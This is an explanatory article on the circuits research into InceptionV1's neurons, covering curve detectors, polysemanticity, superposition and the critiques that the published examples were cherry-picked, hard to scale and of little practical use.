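# Critiques of vision circuit analysis: selection, scale and practical use

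## What vision circuit analysis was, and the three complaints against it

Vision circuit analysis studies image-recognition networks by working out what individual neurons detect and how the connections between them build one detector out of others. A small team at OpenAI did most of it between 2018 and 2021, largely on a single network, InceptionV1. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and much later work on language models builds on it. The team thought it had found readable algorithms in the weights of a system that most people treated as a black box. Critics objected that the team had shown its best examples, that the method needed too much skilled labour to reach larger networks, and that nobody had built anything useful with it.

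### How InceptionV1 sorts images

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, trained it on about 1.2 million labelled ImageNet images. The combined predictions of seven versions won that year's ImageNet classification contest, with the right category missing from the top five for only 6.67% of the test images.

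The network receives a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values at each, and passes it through 22 layers of adjustable weights. Each layer holds many small detectors. A detector looks at a small window of the previous layer's output, multiplies each value there by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Then it does the same at the next position, with the same weights, until it has covered the whole grid. This sliding operation is the "convolution" in "convolutional network". In symbols, detector $j$ fires at position $(x,y)$ with strength

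$$a_j(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_j+\sum_i\sum_{u,v} W_{ij}(u,v)\,a_i(x+u,\,y+v)\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the output of detector $i$ in the layer below, $W_{ij}(u,v)$ is the weight that detector $j$ gives to detector $i$ at offset $(u,v)$ within the window, and $b_j$ is a constant. A positive weight means that the earlier detector excites the later one, a negative weight that it inhibits it. Nobody writes these weights by hand. Training adjusts them, a little at a time, until the final answers come out right.

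In the circuits literature, "neuron" (or "unit") means one such detector across all its positions, though some older papers used the word for the detector at a single position. Layer mixed3b has 480 neurons and a grid of 28 by 28 positions, so each of its neurons runs 784 times on every photograph. The team estimated that the whole network has around 10,000 neurons.

Neurons at different depths respond to different things. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a study that mapped a million of the network's internal responses, found textures and simple patterns in the early layers, things such as eyes, leaves and water in the middle layers, and combinations close to the final categories in the late layers. In a middle layer, separate responses to windows, a crane and water provide evidence for "fireboat". Sand and water are also separate there, but by the last layer they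 have merged into something close to the category "sandbar". A final set of weights turns the last layer's output into a score for each of the 1,000 categories.

### Features, circuits and the neurons that resist reading

A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Often a single neuron represents a feature, but sometimes a weighted mix of neurons is a better unit. Researchers call such a mix a direction, because a layer's activations at one position form a list of numbers, and the mix defines a direction in the space of possible lists. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which supplied many of the tools used in later work, gives the example of adding a neuron that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics. The resulting direction responds to black-and-white mosaics.

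To find out what a neuron detects, the team relied heavily on two kinds of picture. Dataset examples are real images, usually the ones in a large collection that make the neuron fire hardest. Feature visualizations are synthetic images. To make one, the researcher starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron, shifts every pixel in the direction that makes the neuron fire more, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces an image that excites the neuron strongly but looks like static to people. So practitioners penalise fine-grained noise, and they jitter, rotate or rescale the image between steps so that only robust patterns survive.

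Researchers can use synthetic images and dataset examples to correct their reading of each other. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a, the synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several dissimilar images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and even included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled a dog's coat.

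Neurons in one layer often form families that detect variants of the same thing. The best-known family is the curve detectors, each tuned to curves at a different angle. Researchers had not expected to find another family, the high-low frequency detectors, which fire when one side of their window holds fine detail and the other side is smooth. These also differ in orientation. They probably help find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background, and neurons in the next layer use them to detect boundaries. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, but warned that many of the groupings were categories of convenience.

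A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars, and its weights show that it responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. An earlier neuron that detects black-and-white images has an even simpler circuit. Nearly all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it fires when colour is absent. In both cases, the weights can be interpreted only by someone who already knows what the connected neurons detect, so the team studied individual neurons at length before turning to the connections.

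Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. (The 2017 article listed cats, foxes and cars for the same unit.) Its feature visualizations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items, so the neuron is not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

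The car detector suggests how this mixing comes about. The network has a clean car neuron in mixed4c, but in the next layer it spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. The team called this superposition, meaning that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can distinguish them by the overall pattern of activity, and the network saves neurons for other uses.

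### The Circuits thread and its three claims

In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights. Gabriel Goh built on this work and found the first of the recurring patterns the team later called motifs. Nick Cammarata then extended the work to larger and deeper circuits and studied curve detectors in detail, while Ludwig Schubert analysed the high-low frequency family. Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, with Schubert and Cammarata, built the software that made it practical to look at so many neurons.

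Their results appeared from March 2020 into 2021 in *Distill*, an online journal known for interactive articles, in a series called the Circuits thread. The journal invited short articles on single circuits or small families of features instead of full papers, described them as early-stage exploratory research, and asked experts in neighbouring fields for critical commentary to run alongside. Besides the articles on curve and high-low frequency detectors, the series included others on symmetric weights, ways of displaying weights, and how neurons become organised when a layer splits into branches. The series stopped growing in 2021. By then Olah had left for Anthropic, the AI company he helped to found, and the effort there moved to language models, as its chief executive Dario Amodei recounts in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

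The opening essay of the thread set out what the whole programme was betting on. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims and labelled them speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
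3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The essay's word for this is universality.

The essay modeled its three claims on the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong. It accepts that its own third claim might also be wrong. Its only evidence for that claim is anecdotal. A few low-level features, including curve detectors, appeared in several different networks, some of them trained on photographs of places. Circuit analysis depends on the first two claims. If only the third were false, the work could continue, but researchers would be confined to a handful of important models.

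The first claim is also a strong one, that after thousands of hours of study the *typical* neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, turns out to be understandable. Polysemantic neurons are a known exception, and the essay calls them a major challenge. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the thread, concedes that not every neuron is meaningful, but says that if every neuron were, there would be a path to reverse-engineering networks completely.

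*Zoom In* acknowledges that the research community was divided over these claims. Some researchers regard meaningful neurons as almost trivially real, while others think networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns invisible to humans, and suspect that the neurons that look meaningful have been misread. The essay also reports a worry within interpretability that outsiders do not take the field seriously and find it "too qualitative". It replies that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result.

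Olah and colleagues acknowledged in the essay that some researchers want benchmarks for interpretability methods and others want user studies. They preferred to have their work judged by the standard of natural science, under which a good claim about a circuit is a falsifiable one. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The best-known critics held the work to a different standard.

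### The three complaints

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made all three complaints in a 2023 series of blog posts, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, and discussed the series that May in an interview with Filan (2023). Two years later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made a similar case for general readers in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and he, Hiscott and Casper were all concerned about the dangers that interpretability is meant to reduce. They were criticizing mechanistic interpretability in general, most of which had by then moved to language models, and they traced the habits they objected to back to the vision work.

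The complaint about selection is that the published neurons and circuits were the ones that were easy to interpret. Casper argued that papers in this tradition build their case on a series of chosen examples, and that a random neuron from a deep layer usually gives a much less clear picture. Hendrycks and Hiscott likewise say that feature visualizations are often abstract and strange-looking when they aren't cherry-picked.

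The complaint about scale is that the method depends on expert labour. Casper argues that a person has to come up with each hypothesis about what a circuit does, which is feasible for simple mechanisms in small networks but may never be feasible for the mechanisms that matter. Hendrycks and Hiscott point to a DeepMind study of one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The study took months and gave only a partial explanation. They also argue that a description short enough for a person to hold in mind is unlikely to capture a model whose weights fill terabytes.

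The complaint about usefulness is that the work has not given engineers tools that compete with the alternatives. Casper told Filan that exploratory research can be valuable, but that its value is hard to judge until someone applies it, and that benchmarks and real applications give a clearer signal of progress. Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and call the returns on more than a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". Potts (August 2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

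None of the three complaints is that a particular published account is false. Casper thought the curve-detector work very thorough. Researchers test whether such an account is true by intervening on the network. They switch neurons off, edit weights or replace a circuit with a hand-built copy, and check that the behaviour changes as the account predicts. A reader could accept all of those results and still think the critics were right.

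The selection complaint is about what proportion of neurons can be explained. Answering it requires drawing neurons at random, or going through a whole layer, and counting how many have an explanation that holds up. Even a careful case study cannot provide this count, because a person chose the neuron. The count also depends on what "readable" means, and a researcher who has spent a week on a neuron is a poor judge of that. A better test is to show other people the pictures and see whether they can predict what the neuron will do.

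Judging the complaint about scale requires knowing how long a person needs to analyze a neuron or a circuit, how that time grows with the size of the network, and how much of the work a program can do. An automatic method that labels every neuron in an afternoon does little to settle the complaint unless someone also measures how accurate the labels are.

To test whether an interpretability tool is useful, two groups should attempt the same task, one with the tool and one with whatever engineers would otherwise use. The task should have a known right answer. Casper helped build a benchmark of this kind, in which the task is to find a Trojan, a hidden trigger that the experimenters have planted in an image classifier to make it misbehave on cue. A true explanation could fail such a test because it explains something nobody needed to know, and a crude tool could pass it.

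## Hand case studies: the curve detectors

The most thorough study in the Circuits thread covers ten neurons in layer mixed3b. Each fires when a curved line or boundary appears in its receptive field at a particular angle. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them. In 2020 they published an article on how the neurons behave, and in 2021 another on how the network builds them.

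The team studied curve detectors to make progress on the dispute over whether meaningful neurons exist, not because they had a special interest in curves. Nearly everyone accepted edge detectors, which form in the first layer of most image networks, while many doubted the reported detectors for ears, cars and faces. Curves lie somewhere between. A computer can draw them at any angle and radius, which makes exact tests possible, and the neurons sit only a few layers deep, so a researcher can follow every connection back to the pixels. The team would have considered it substantial progress if sceptics had conceded that at least curve detectors exist. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, was not surprised by the disagreement, because machine learning had no tradition of evaluating claims about what a neuron detects. The team borrowed several methods from visual neuroscience,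 which does have such a tradition.

### Seven arguments

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four of them rest on behaviour, that is, on which images make the neurons fire:

1. Feature visualization. When researchers optimise an image to make one of the neurons fire, they reliably get a curve. The procedure adds to the image only what makes the neuron fire more, so the curve is a cause of the firing and not a bystander.
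2. Dataset examples. The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves at the expected angle. Photographs that excite it moderately tend to contain flawed curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. Synthetic examples. The neurons respond as expected to computer-drawn curves of varying angle, curvature and background, and do not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
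4. Joint tuning. When researchers rotate a photograph that excites one curve neuron, that neuron gradually falls silent and the neuron tuned to the next angle takes over.

The other three rest on the weights:

5. Feature implementation. A researcher who follows the weights into a curve neuron can read off a procedure for detecting curves, and finds no sign of a second procedure that would make the neuron fire for something else.
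6. Feature use. The later neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional bends.
7. Handwritten circuits. Someone who has understood the procedure can set the weights of a new network by hand and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

These seven pieces of evidence are not independent. The arguments from weights depend on knowing what the earlier neurons detect, which the team decided largely from feature visualizations and dataset examples. If the team had drawn the wrong conclusion from those images about a whole layer, their reading of the weights would have been wrong too. The handwritten circuit is less exposed to this problem because running it tests whether it responds to curves.

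The arguments also support different claims. It is fairly easy to show that the picture contains a curve when such a neuron fires strongly. It is harder to show that the neuron responds to curves in general, whatever their radius, colour or texture, and harder still to show that it responds to nothing else. Olah and colleagues conceded that their arguments do not fully rule out a second kind of stimulus and show only that any such stimulus must be rare or excite the neurons more weakly. They thought this met the standard of evidence in neuroscience.

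### One neuron and 800 photographs

To find out whether the neurons respond to anything besides curves, the team closely studied one of them, neuron 379 in mixed3b (written 3b:379), on real images. They studied only one because some of the work was manual. Before the network sets negative totals to zero, this neuron's total averages about −200, and it fires in only about 11% of cases. The frequency of firings falls exponentially as they get stronger.

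The team drew images at random from every level of the neuron's activation, whereas most pictures of what a neuron detects show only what excites it most. The images that excited 3b:379 most had curves like the one in its feature visualization. Images that excited it less had curves that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. When the neuron's total input was near zero, the images mostly had straight lines or no arcs at all, and when it was most negative, they had curves turned more than 45 degrees from the neuron's own angle. A neuron that responded to something merely correlated with curves would be unlikely to produce such an orderly progression.

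The neuron might still have been a clock detector, since many of the images that activated it most were of clocks. From the weights and the previous layer's outputs, the team calculated exactly how much each earlier neuron had contributed to a given firing. They then used feature visualization to turn these contributions into pictures, which showed that the neuron was responding to the curves in the images.

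Next, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by eye into four classes, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired for each. A "curve" ran across most of the image at close to the neuron's angle. An "imperfect curve" had at least one significant defect, such as being too flat or having a corner. An "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees off, and an "unrelated" image had no curve. When the team compared his labels with the neuron's activity, the classes separated cleanly by activation level.

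Cammarata had not noticed a curve in many of the images that made 3b:379 fire. The team examined the contribution pictures for these images, found subtle curves in many of them, and concluded that in such cases the neuron was better at spotting curves than a person. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether the faint curves were real. The team may well have been right about the subtle curves, but they used one of their own tools to overrule the labeller in a way that favoured their hypothesis.

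The other awkward result came from how Cammarata sampled. He drew a fixed number of images from each band of activity, so strong firings were far more common in his sample than in ImageNet. When the team weighted the labels by how common each level of activity is, strong firings became too rare to see on the chart, and most of the images that counted as curves lay where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. For the same reason, they did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual way to show how many targets a detector catches and how many of its detections are correct.

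Instead they measured each level's contribution to expected value, which is the strength of a firing multiplied by how often firings of that strength occur. With $p(a)$ for the probability of activation $a$, the share that belongs to curves is

$$\frac{\sum_a a\,p(a)\,P(\text{curve}\mid a)}{\sum_a a\,p(a)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose we run a neuron on 1,000 image patches. It does not fire on 890, fires at strength 10 on 100 patches, and fires at strength 150 on the last 10. The weak firings add up to 1,000 and the strong ones to 1,500, so 1% of the patches produce 60% of the neuron's output. Now suppose a labeller finds curves in 9 of the 10 strong cases and 20 of the 100 weak ones. Only 29 of the 110 firings, or 26%, are for curves, but they account for $9\times150+20\times10=1{,}550$ of the total output of 2,500, or 62%.

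Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total for 3b:379 by this measure. Weighting by strength is reasonable because a firing of 150 moves later neurons fifteen times as far as a firing of 10. The team called the measure conservative because some steps in a network pass on only the highest value in a neighbourhood, which favours strong firings even more. They attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

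That explanation is plausible, but the labelling experiment cannot confirm it. One person, an author of the study, did all the sorting, and "imperfect curve" is open to interpretation. A second labeller who did not know the hypothesis would have shown how much the 55% depends on one person's judgment. The experiment also covered only one of the ten neurons.

### Drawing curves to order

Computer-drawn curves avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows the exact angle and radius of each one. The team drew curves over a grid of angles and radii and recorded how the neurons responded. Some drawings excited a neuron far more than photographs usually do, up to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Changing a curve's colour or filling it in made little difference.

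Each neuron fired within a limited range of angles and tolerated a wide range of radii. The range of angles was wider for tight curves than for gentle ones, as one would expect, because a tighter curve turns through more directions within the same window. The neurons also responded partially to straight edges, which can be seen as curves of infinite radius, so they might respond to any shape that points the right way. To test this, the team drew corners and rounded them off step by step. The firing grew stronger at each step.

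In the same experiment, changes in angle or radius that a person could barely see sometimes shifted a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile, and found the same problem in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer. "Fires for curves at this angle, and less as the angle changes" is therefore a good description of the neuron's average behavior, but a prediction based on it can be badly wrong for any single image.

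Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later reran the synthetic-curve experiment on the same network. The experiment reproduced the known family and also found some detectors that the neuron-by-neuron study had missed. The standard conversion of InceptionV1 to newer software had introduced small differences in one step that significantly changed the network's behaviour, so Gorton had to correct them first. The test also works on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches instead of sliding a window across it as convolutional networks do. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studied their curve detectors by drawing a curve in every patch of an image and plotting responses by angle.

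### How the network builds a curve detector

A curve neuron in mixed3b connects to each neuron in the layer below, mixed3a, through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each position in its window. Some mixed3a neurons are simpler curve detectors. When an earlier detector and a later one are tuned to similar angles, the positive weights between them lie along an arc in the shape of the curve that the later neuron detects. The later neuron's activation increases when the earlier detector responds to a small piece of curve running in the right direction at any point on the arc. When the two are tuned to opposite angles, the weights along the arc are negative.

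The negative weights seem to cancel what the team called echoes, which are weak responses to curves turned 180 degrees from a detector's preferred angle. The simpler curve detectors in mixed3a and the layer before it have echoes, but the mixed3b detectors don't. When a mixed3b detector's input contains a curve turned 180 degrees from its preferred angle, the early detectors that share its preference respond weakly. The early detectors tuned to the opposite angle respond strongly, and their negative weights reduce the mixed3b detector's total input.

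The curve detectors are built up over five layers. Edge filters combine into rudimentary lines, those combine into proper lines and early curves, and these lines and curves combine into the full detectors. The weights rotate with the angle of the curve each neuron detects, so an explanation of one curve neuron also covers the other nine. Similar symmetries in the earlier layers cut the amount to explain about fiftyfold.

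This account is incomplete. The team's pictures of the weights combine two successive steps of the network into one and ignore that negative values are set to zero in between. A long tail of smaller weights connects the curve neurons to other features, and Olah and colleagues said they did not understand what many of these weights do. The team also could not explain why curve detectors are excited by short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, as well as by curves. They suggested that wheel spokes and clock markings might be responsible, or that the effect might be a by-product of a convenient way to build the circuit, but they did not favour any one explanation.

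### The handwritten copy

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the account to build curve detectors from scratch. Olah made the first version and Cammarata expanded it. They wrote a small Python program that set the weights by the procedure they had worked out, without copying the learned ones. It set about 50,000 weights for what Olah described as hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in an artificial family of curve detectors.

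The team then showed the artificial and natural neurons the same drawn curves. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and angles. That judgement comes from side-by-side plots, and drawn curves are the easiest material for such a comparison. Unlike the natural neurons, the artificial ones were not robust to colour and texture, so the two would differ more on photographs. The team also substituted the artificial neurons into the circuit and compared performance, which is a harder test because errors that look small on a plot can affect later layers.

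The hand-written copy's success on drawn curves shows that its procedure is sufficient to detect curves, but InceptionV1 could use a different one, since a programmer could write several quite different curve detectors. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this procedure comes from its learned weights, where arcs of positive weights are visible. Neither piece of evidence would be convincing alone, but together they make a strong case for the main mechanism. They don't explain how the network's detectors work across colours and textures, an ability the copy did not reproduce.

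### Is curve detection too easy?

Casper accepted nearly all of this and saw little room for plausible doubt about how these neurons work. But he objected to the task, because anyone could have guessed that the circuit would find edges in pixels and curves in edges. He made the same complaint about later studies of language models, including one of a small network that does modular addition. Engineers use neural networks for problems where nobody can write down the answer, and he expected the dangerous failures of advanced systems to come from mechanisms that are harder to guess. He also suspected that researchers had picked tasks likely to give clean results, because their papers did not explain how they chose the tasks.

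The last point is unfair to the curve study, which gave its reasons at length, though none of them concerned safety. The team wanted to find out whether any neuron has a meaning that survives close examination, and an easy case was right for that question. Everyone recognises a curve and a computer can draw one, whereas a more exotic feature would have left more to argue about.

The team also disputed that the task was easy, pointing out that classical computer vision has never really solved curve detection in natural photographs. The learned circuit handles colour and texture and the handwritten copy does not, which shows that the circuit does more than a person would guess. But the part the team managed to rewrite by hand was the part a person could guess, as Casper's argument would predict.

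The high-low frequency detectors are a better answer to him, because nobody had guessed that they existed. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes tests with synthetic images, much like those used on the curve detectors. Each neuron again fired for a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered the full circle. So the method can explain a feature that nobody had predicted. These are still simple features in an early layer, however, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some of the tests take a lot more effort on abstract features. For a dog-head neuron, for instance, they suggested making synthetic examples by rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from different angles. They expected the arguments from weights to remain easy to apply to such features.

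Interpretation first becomes difficult one layer later, in mixed4a, where abstract shapes give way to objects. Neuron 406 in that layer looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it has puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The dataset examples suggest that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, and the team decided to describe it as a tilted circle detector instead. They presented it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

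Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the individual neurons in the curve study give a fractured view of something continuous. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. Their variant groups directions into blocks, so that one feature can occupy several dimensions. A single block stayed active for curves at every angle, and its output traced a closed loop as the angle changed.

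Fel and colleagues broke that loop into repeating components, much as one breaks a sound into frequencies. Three of them accounted for 89% of the variation. The largest, at 59%, goes round once as the curve turns through 360 degrees. The next, at 18%, goes round twice, so it has the same value for a curve and that curve turned upside down. Fel and colleagues link this component to the original project's observation that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

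On this interpretation, the behavioural results for the ten neurons still hold, but each neuron partially measures the same quantity, the angle of a curve. This fits poorly with the opening essay's claim that features correspond to directions, since the angles form a loop, which needs at least two dimensions. Other researchers have since used the original study as a reference point. Fel and colleagues tried their method on curves because the answer was already known, and Gorton chose the curve detectors because they were probably the best-characterised neurons in the network.

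The study refutes the strongest sceptical position, that neurons which seem meaningful always turn out to be misread, because one good counterexample is enough. It is much weaker evidence against the view that meaningful neurons exist but the uninterpretable ones matter more to what the network does. It also doesn't show how common meaningful neurons are, because the team chose these ten for already looking like curve detectors, and all ten are versions of the same thing. They make up about 2% of the 480 neurons in mixed3b and about 0.1% of the network. If the team had instead drawn ten neurons at random from the whole network and found clear explanations for all ten, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that at least 74% of the network's neurons have clear explanations, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05.

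## Counting neurons: were the published ones the readable minority?

### The cherry-picking argument

Casper bases the selection complaint on a comparison between two sets of synthetic images. Those on the cover of *Feature Visualization* are easy to describe and to form hypotheses from. The others come from OpenAI Microscope, a public website that holds the same kind of image for the neurons of several vision networks. Casper looked at some from a deep layer of Inception-v4, a later and larger relative of InceptionV1, and found them much less clear. He often works with feature visualizations and considers the Microscope images quite typical.

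The two sets of images come from different networks, so the choice of neurons may not explain the whole difference. Members of the OpenAI team had written in notes to their released code that GoogLeNet's neurons are unusually meaningful, though they did not know why. This weakens Casper's comparison, but it also means that the team did its best-known work on an unusually favourable network.

Casper raises the same objection to the circuits in *Zoom In*, which the team chose from a huge number of candidates without correcting for how many there were. Layer mixed3b has 480 neurons and the layer below it has 256, which makes 122,880 pairs between those two layers alone. If one pair in a thousand had weights that looked meaningful by accident, a researcher would have about 120 such pairs to choose from. The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of candidates grows. To keep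 the chance of any false find among 122,880 pairs below 5%, the pattern must be one that would arise by accident in fewer than one pair in 2.4 million. Casper also points to experiments from 2020 in which researchers got a network to perform a task just by deleting the weights that did not help. He concludes that it is easy to find a subnetwork that does something recognisable.

He makes a similar point about single neurons. He calls the reading of the cat, fox and car neuron in *Feature Visualization* a great hypothesis, though he thought the car bonnets looked more like pool tables. But he warns that the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead about what it does the rest of the time. He also worries that if researchers judge methods by their best examples, they will develop methods that do well in the best case, while finding faults in a network requires methods that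 do well on average or in the worst case.

The ten curve neurons are about 1% of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, and they provide no evidence about the other 99%. If only one in ten neurons in mixed3b had a clear meaning, the layer would still contain 48 such neurons, more than enough to fill an article's figures.

A random sample is much more informative, even a small one. Suppose a researcher draws 50 neurons by lot from the 1,056 and finds that 20 of them are readable. The best estimate for all five layers is then 40%. With $\hat p$ for the share in the sample, $n$ for the sample size and $z=1.96$, a standard formula for the 95% interval (Wilson's) is

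$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

which here runs from about 28% to 54%. That is a wide range, but it rules out both the view that nearly all the neurons are readable and the view that hardly any are. Narrowing it to about five points either side would take some 370 neurons from a large network. The formula assumes that lots decided which neurons went in, and that the researcher fixed the meaning of "readable" before looking.

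### The survey of the first five layers

Olah and his colleagues went through every neuron in the first five layers of InceptionV1, so they can't be accused of choosing which neurons to include in their early-vision survey. The survey grew out of Olah's project of spending at least a little time thinking about each neuron in the network, and anyone can download the resulting classification. But the team studied the neurons very unevenly, writing whole articles about some and giving many others only a few minutes. It described the families it sorted them into as ad hoc, and left open whether they reflect real divisions in the network or are a somewhat arbitrary scheme that people find helpful.

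Of the 64 neurons in the first layer, conv2d0, 28 are Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle, and most of the others detect contrasts between two colours. A newsletter item on the survey, Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, says these two families make up 85% of the layer, which leaves nine or ten other neurons. The second layer, conv2d1, also has 64 neurons. The team sorted them into seven families, including "complex Gabors", which tolerate small shifts in an edge's position, and again kept a group of uncategorised neurons. About a quarter of the 192 neurons in conv2d2 detect lines, while others respond to tiny curves, corners or textures. The 256 neurons in mixed3a include detectors for small circles, triangles and the absence of colour, as well as the family described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which the team found while characterising the early layers.

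Most of the difficulty is in mixed3b, which has 480 neurons, 45% of the whole survey. The team named more than a dozen families there, including boundary detectors, fur detectors and rudimentary head detectors. But the team found the layer frustrating, because many of its neurons can't be described simply in terms of edges and textures and aren't yet specific to any object either. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body parts but still respond to many other things.

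Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, checked the families of the first two layers by another route. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network, recorded a layer's activity at one random position in each, and used independent component analysis, a method that separates mixed signals into statistically independent parts. From the survey's families they had predicted seven properties that the neurons should track: the frequency, angle and phase of edges, and four colour contrasts. With 16 components the method found all seven in both layers. (A more common method, principal component analysis, missed two of them in the first layer and one in the second.)

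This is some evidence that the families don't just reflect how one team sees the neurons. However, Dey and colleagues judged by eye which component showed which property, and warned that people are more likely to notice changes they expect. They also made no predictions for the uncategorised neurons, which are the ones that matter for the selection complaint.

A family name is only weak evidence that a neuron is readable. The "double curve" detectors in mixed3b have their own family, but they respond to curves at two very different angles, and the team suspected that they were polysemantic. A count of named neurons would include them as successes.

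### What happens deeper in the network

The survey stops where the network is still fairly easy to read. The team's own description of the deeper layers is less encouraging than many of its critics seem to have noticed. An appendix to the 2017 article shows the synthetic image for every channel from layer 3a to layer 5b, with a short comment on each layer. The team recommends layer 4c to visitors, which has neurons for wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes. In 4d some neurons begin to respond to several unrelated concepts. In 4e neurons that mix concepts usually mix things that look alike, such as satellite dishes and sombreros. In 5a the images are harder to interpret, though the concepts behind them are often still specific. The team calls the images in 5b "mostly nonsensical collages" and says the neurons no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. Layer 5b has 1,024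 neurons, almost as many as the five surveyed layers put together.

Measurements on a different image network support the same conclusion. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scores every channel in two successive layers for polysemanticity. The median channel in the deeper layer scored higher than three quarters of the channels in the layer before. However, high-scoring neurons are not always hard to name. Some in the deeper layer responded to dog faces, car wheels or bird wings.

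Other researchers have directly counted the readable neurons in deep layers, and their figures vary widely. The lowest come from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), which studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Gale and colleagues generated 100 synthetic images for each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer, about 11 out of 256, and for 3.1% of the units in the next layer.

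These figures are weaker evidence about readability than they seem. Gale and colleagues told the volunteers to answer no if the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, so a perfect curve detector would have failed. The pictures were also an imperfect guide to the units. In the output layer, where training assigns every unit to a named category, only 59.3% passed. Since those units have known meanings, the roughly four in ten that failed must have done so because of the pictures or the volunteers.

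Gale and colleagues also compared units' responses with the labels of 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. One unit looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies, because Monarchs made up 59 of the 60 photographs that excited it most. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and 72 Monarchs did not excite the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold to include more Monarchs let in so many other photographs that over 99% of those above it showed something else. The unit seems to respond to some feature that Monarchs have more often than other things do. It is fair to deny that it is a butterfly detector, but the test is demanding, because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch and even a small rate of false firing is enough for false cases to far outnumber true ones.

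The same objection applies to InceptionV1. Network Dissection, an automatic labelling method, had rated one unit in GoogLeNet as its best match for "bus", but Gale and colleagues found no buses in the photographs that activated it most strongly. Their results count against calling hidden units object detectors. Casper's opponents could give up that phrase without much loss, since the circuits team mostly described its neurons as detectors of smaller things such as curves, fur or wheels.

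Automatic labels can mislead in the other direction too. MIT CSAIL lists 110 of the 384 units (29%) in one convolutional layer as matching a labelled concept. The method counts a match when the area where a unit fires and the area people marked with the concept overlap by at least 4% of their combined area. In the early-vision survey, the team mentions a neuron in mixed3b that this method matched to cats, although it appeared to detect left-pointing whiskers, which were not on the list of concepts.

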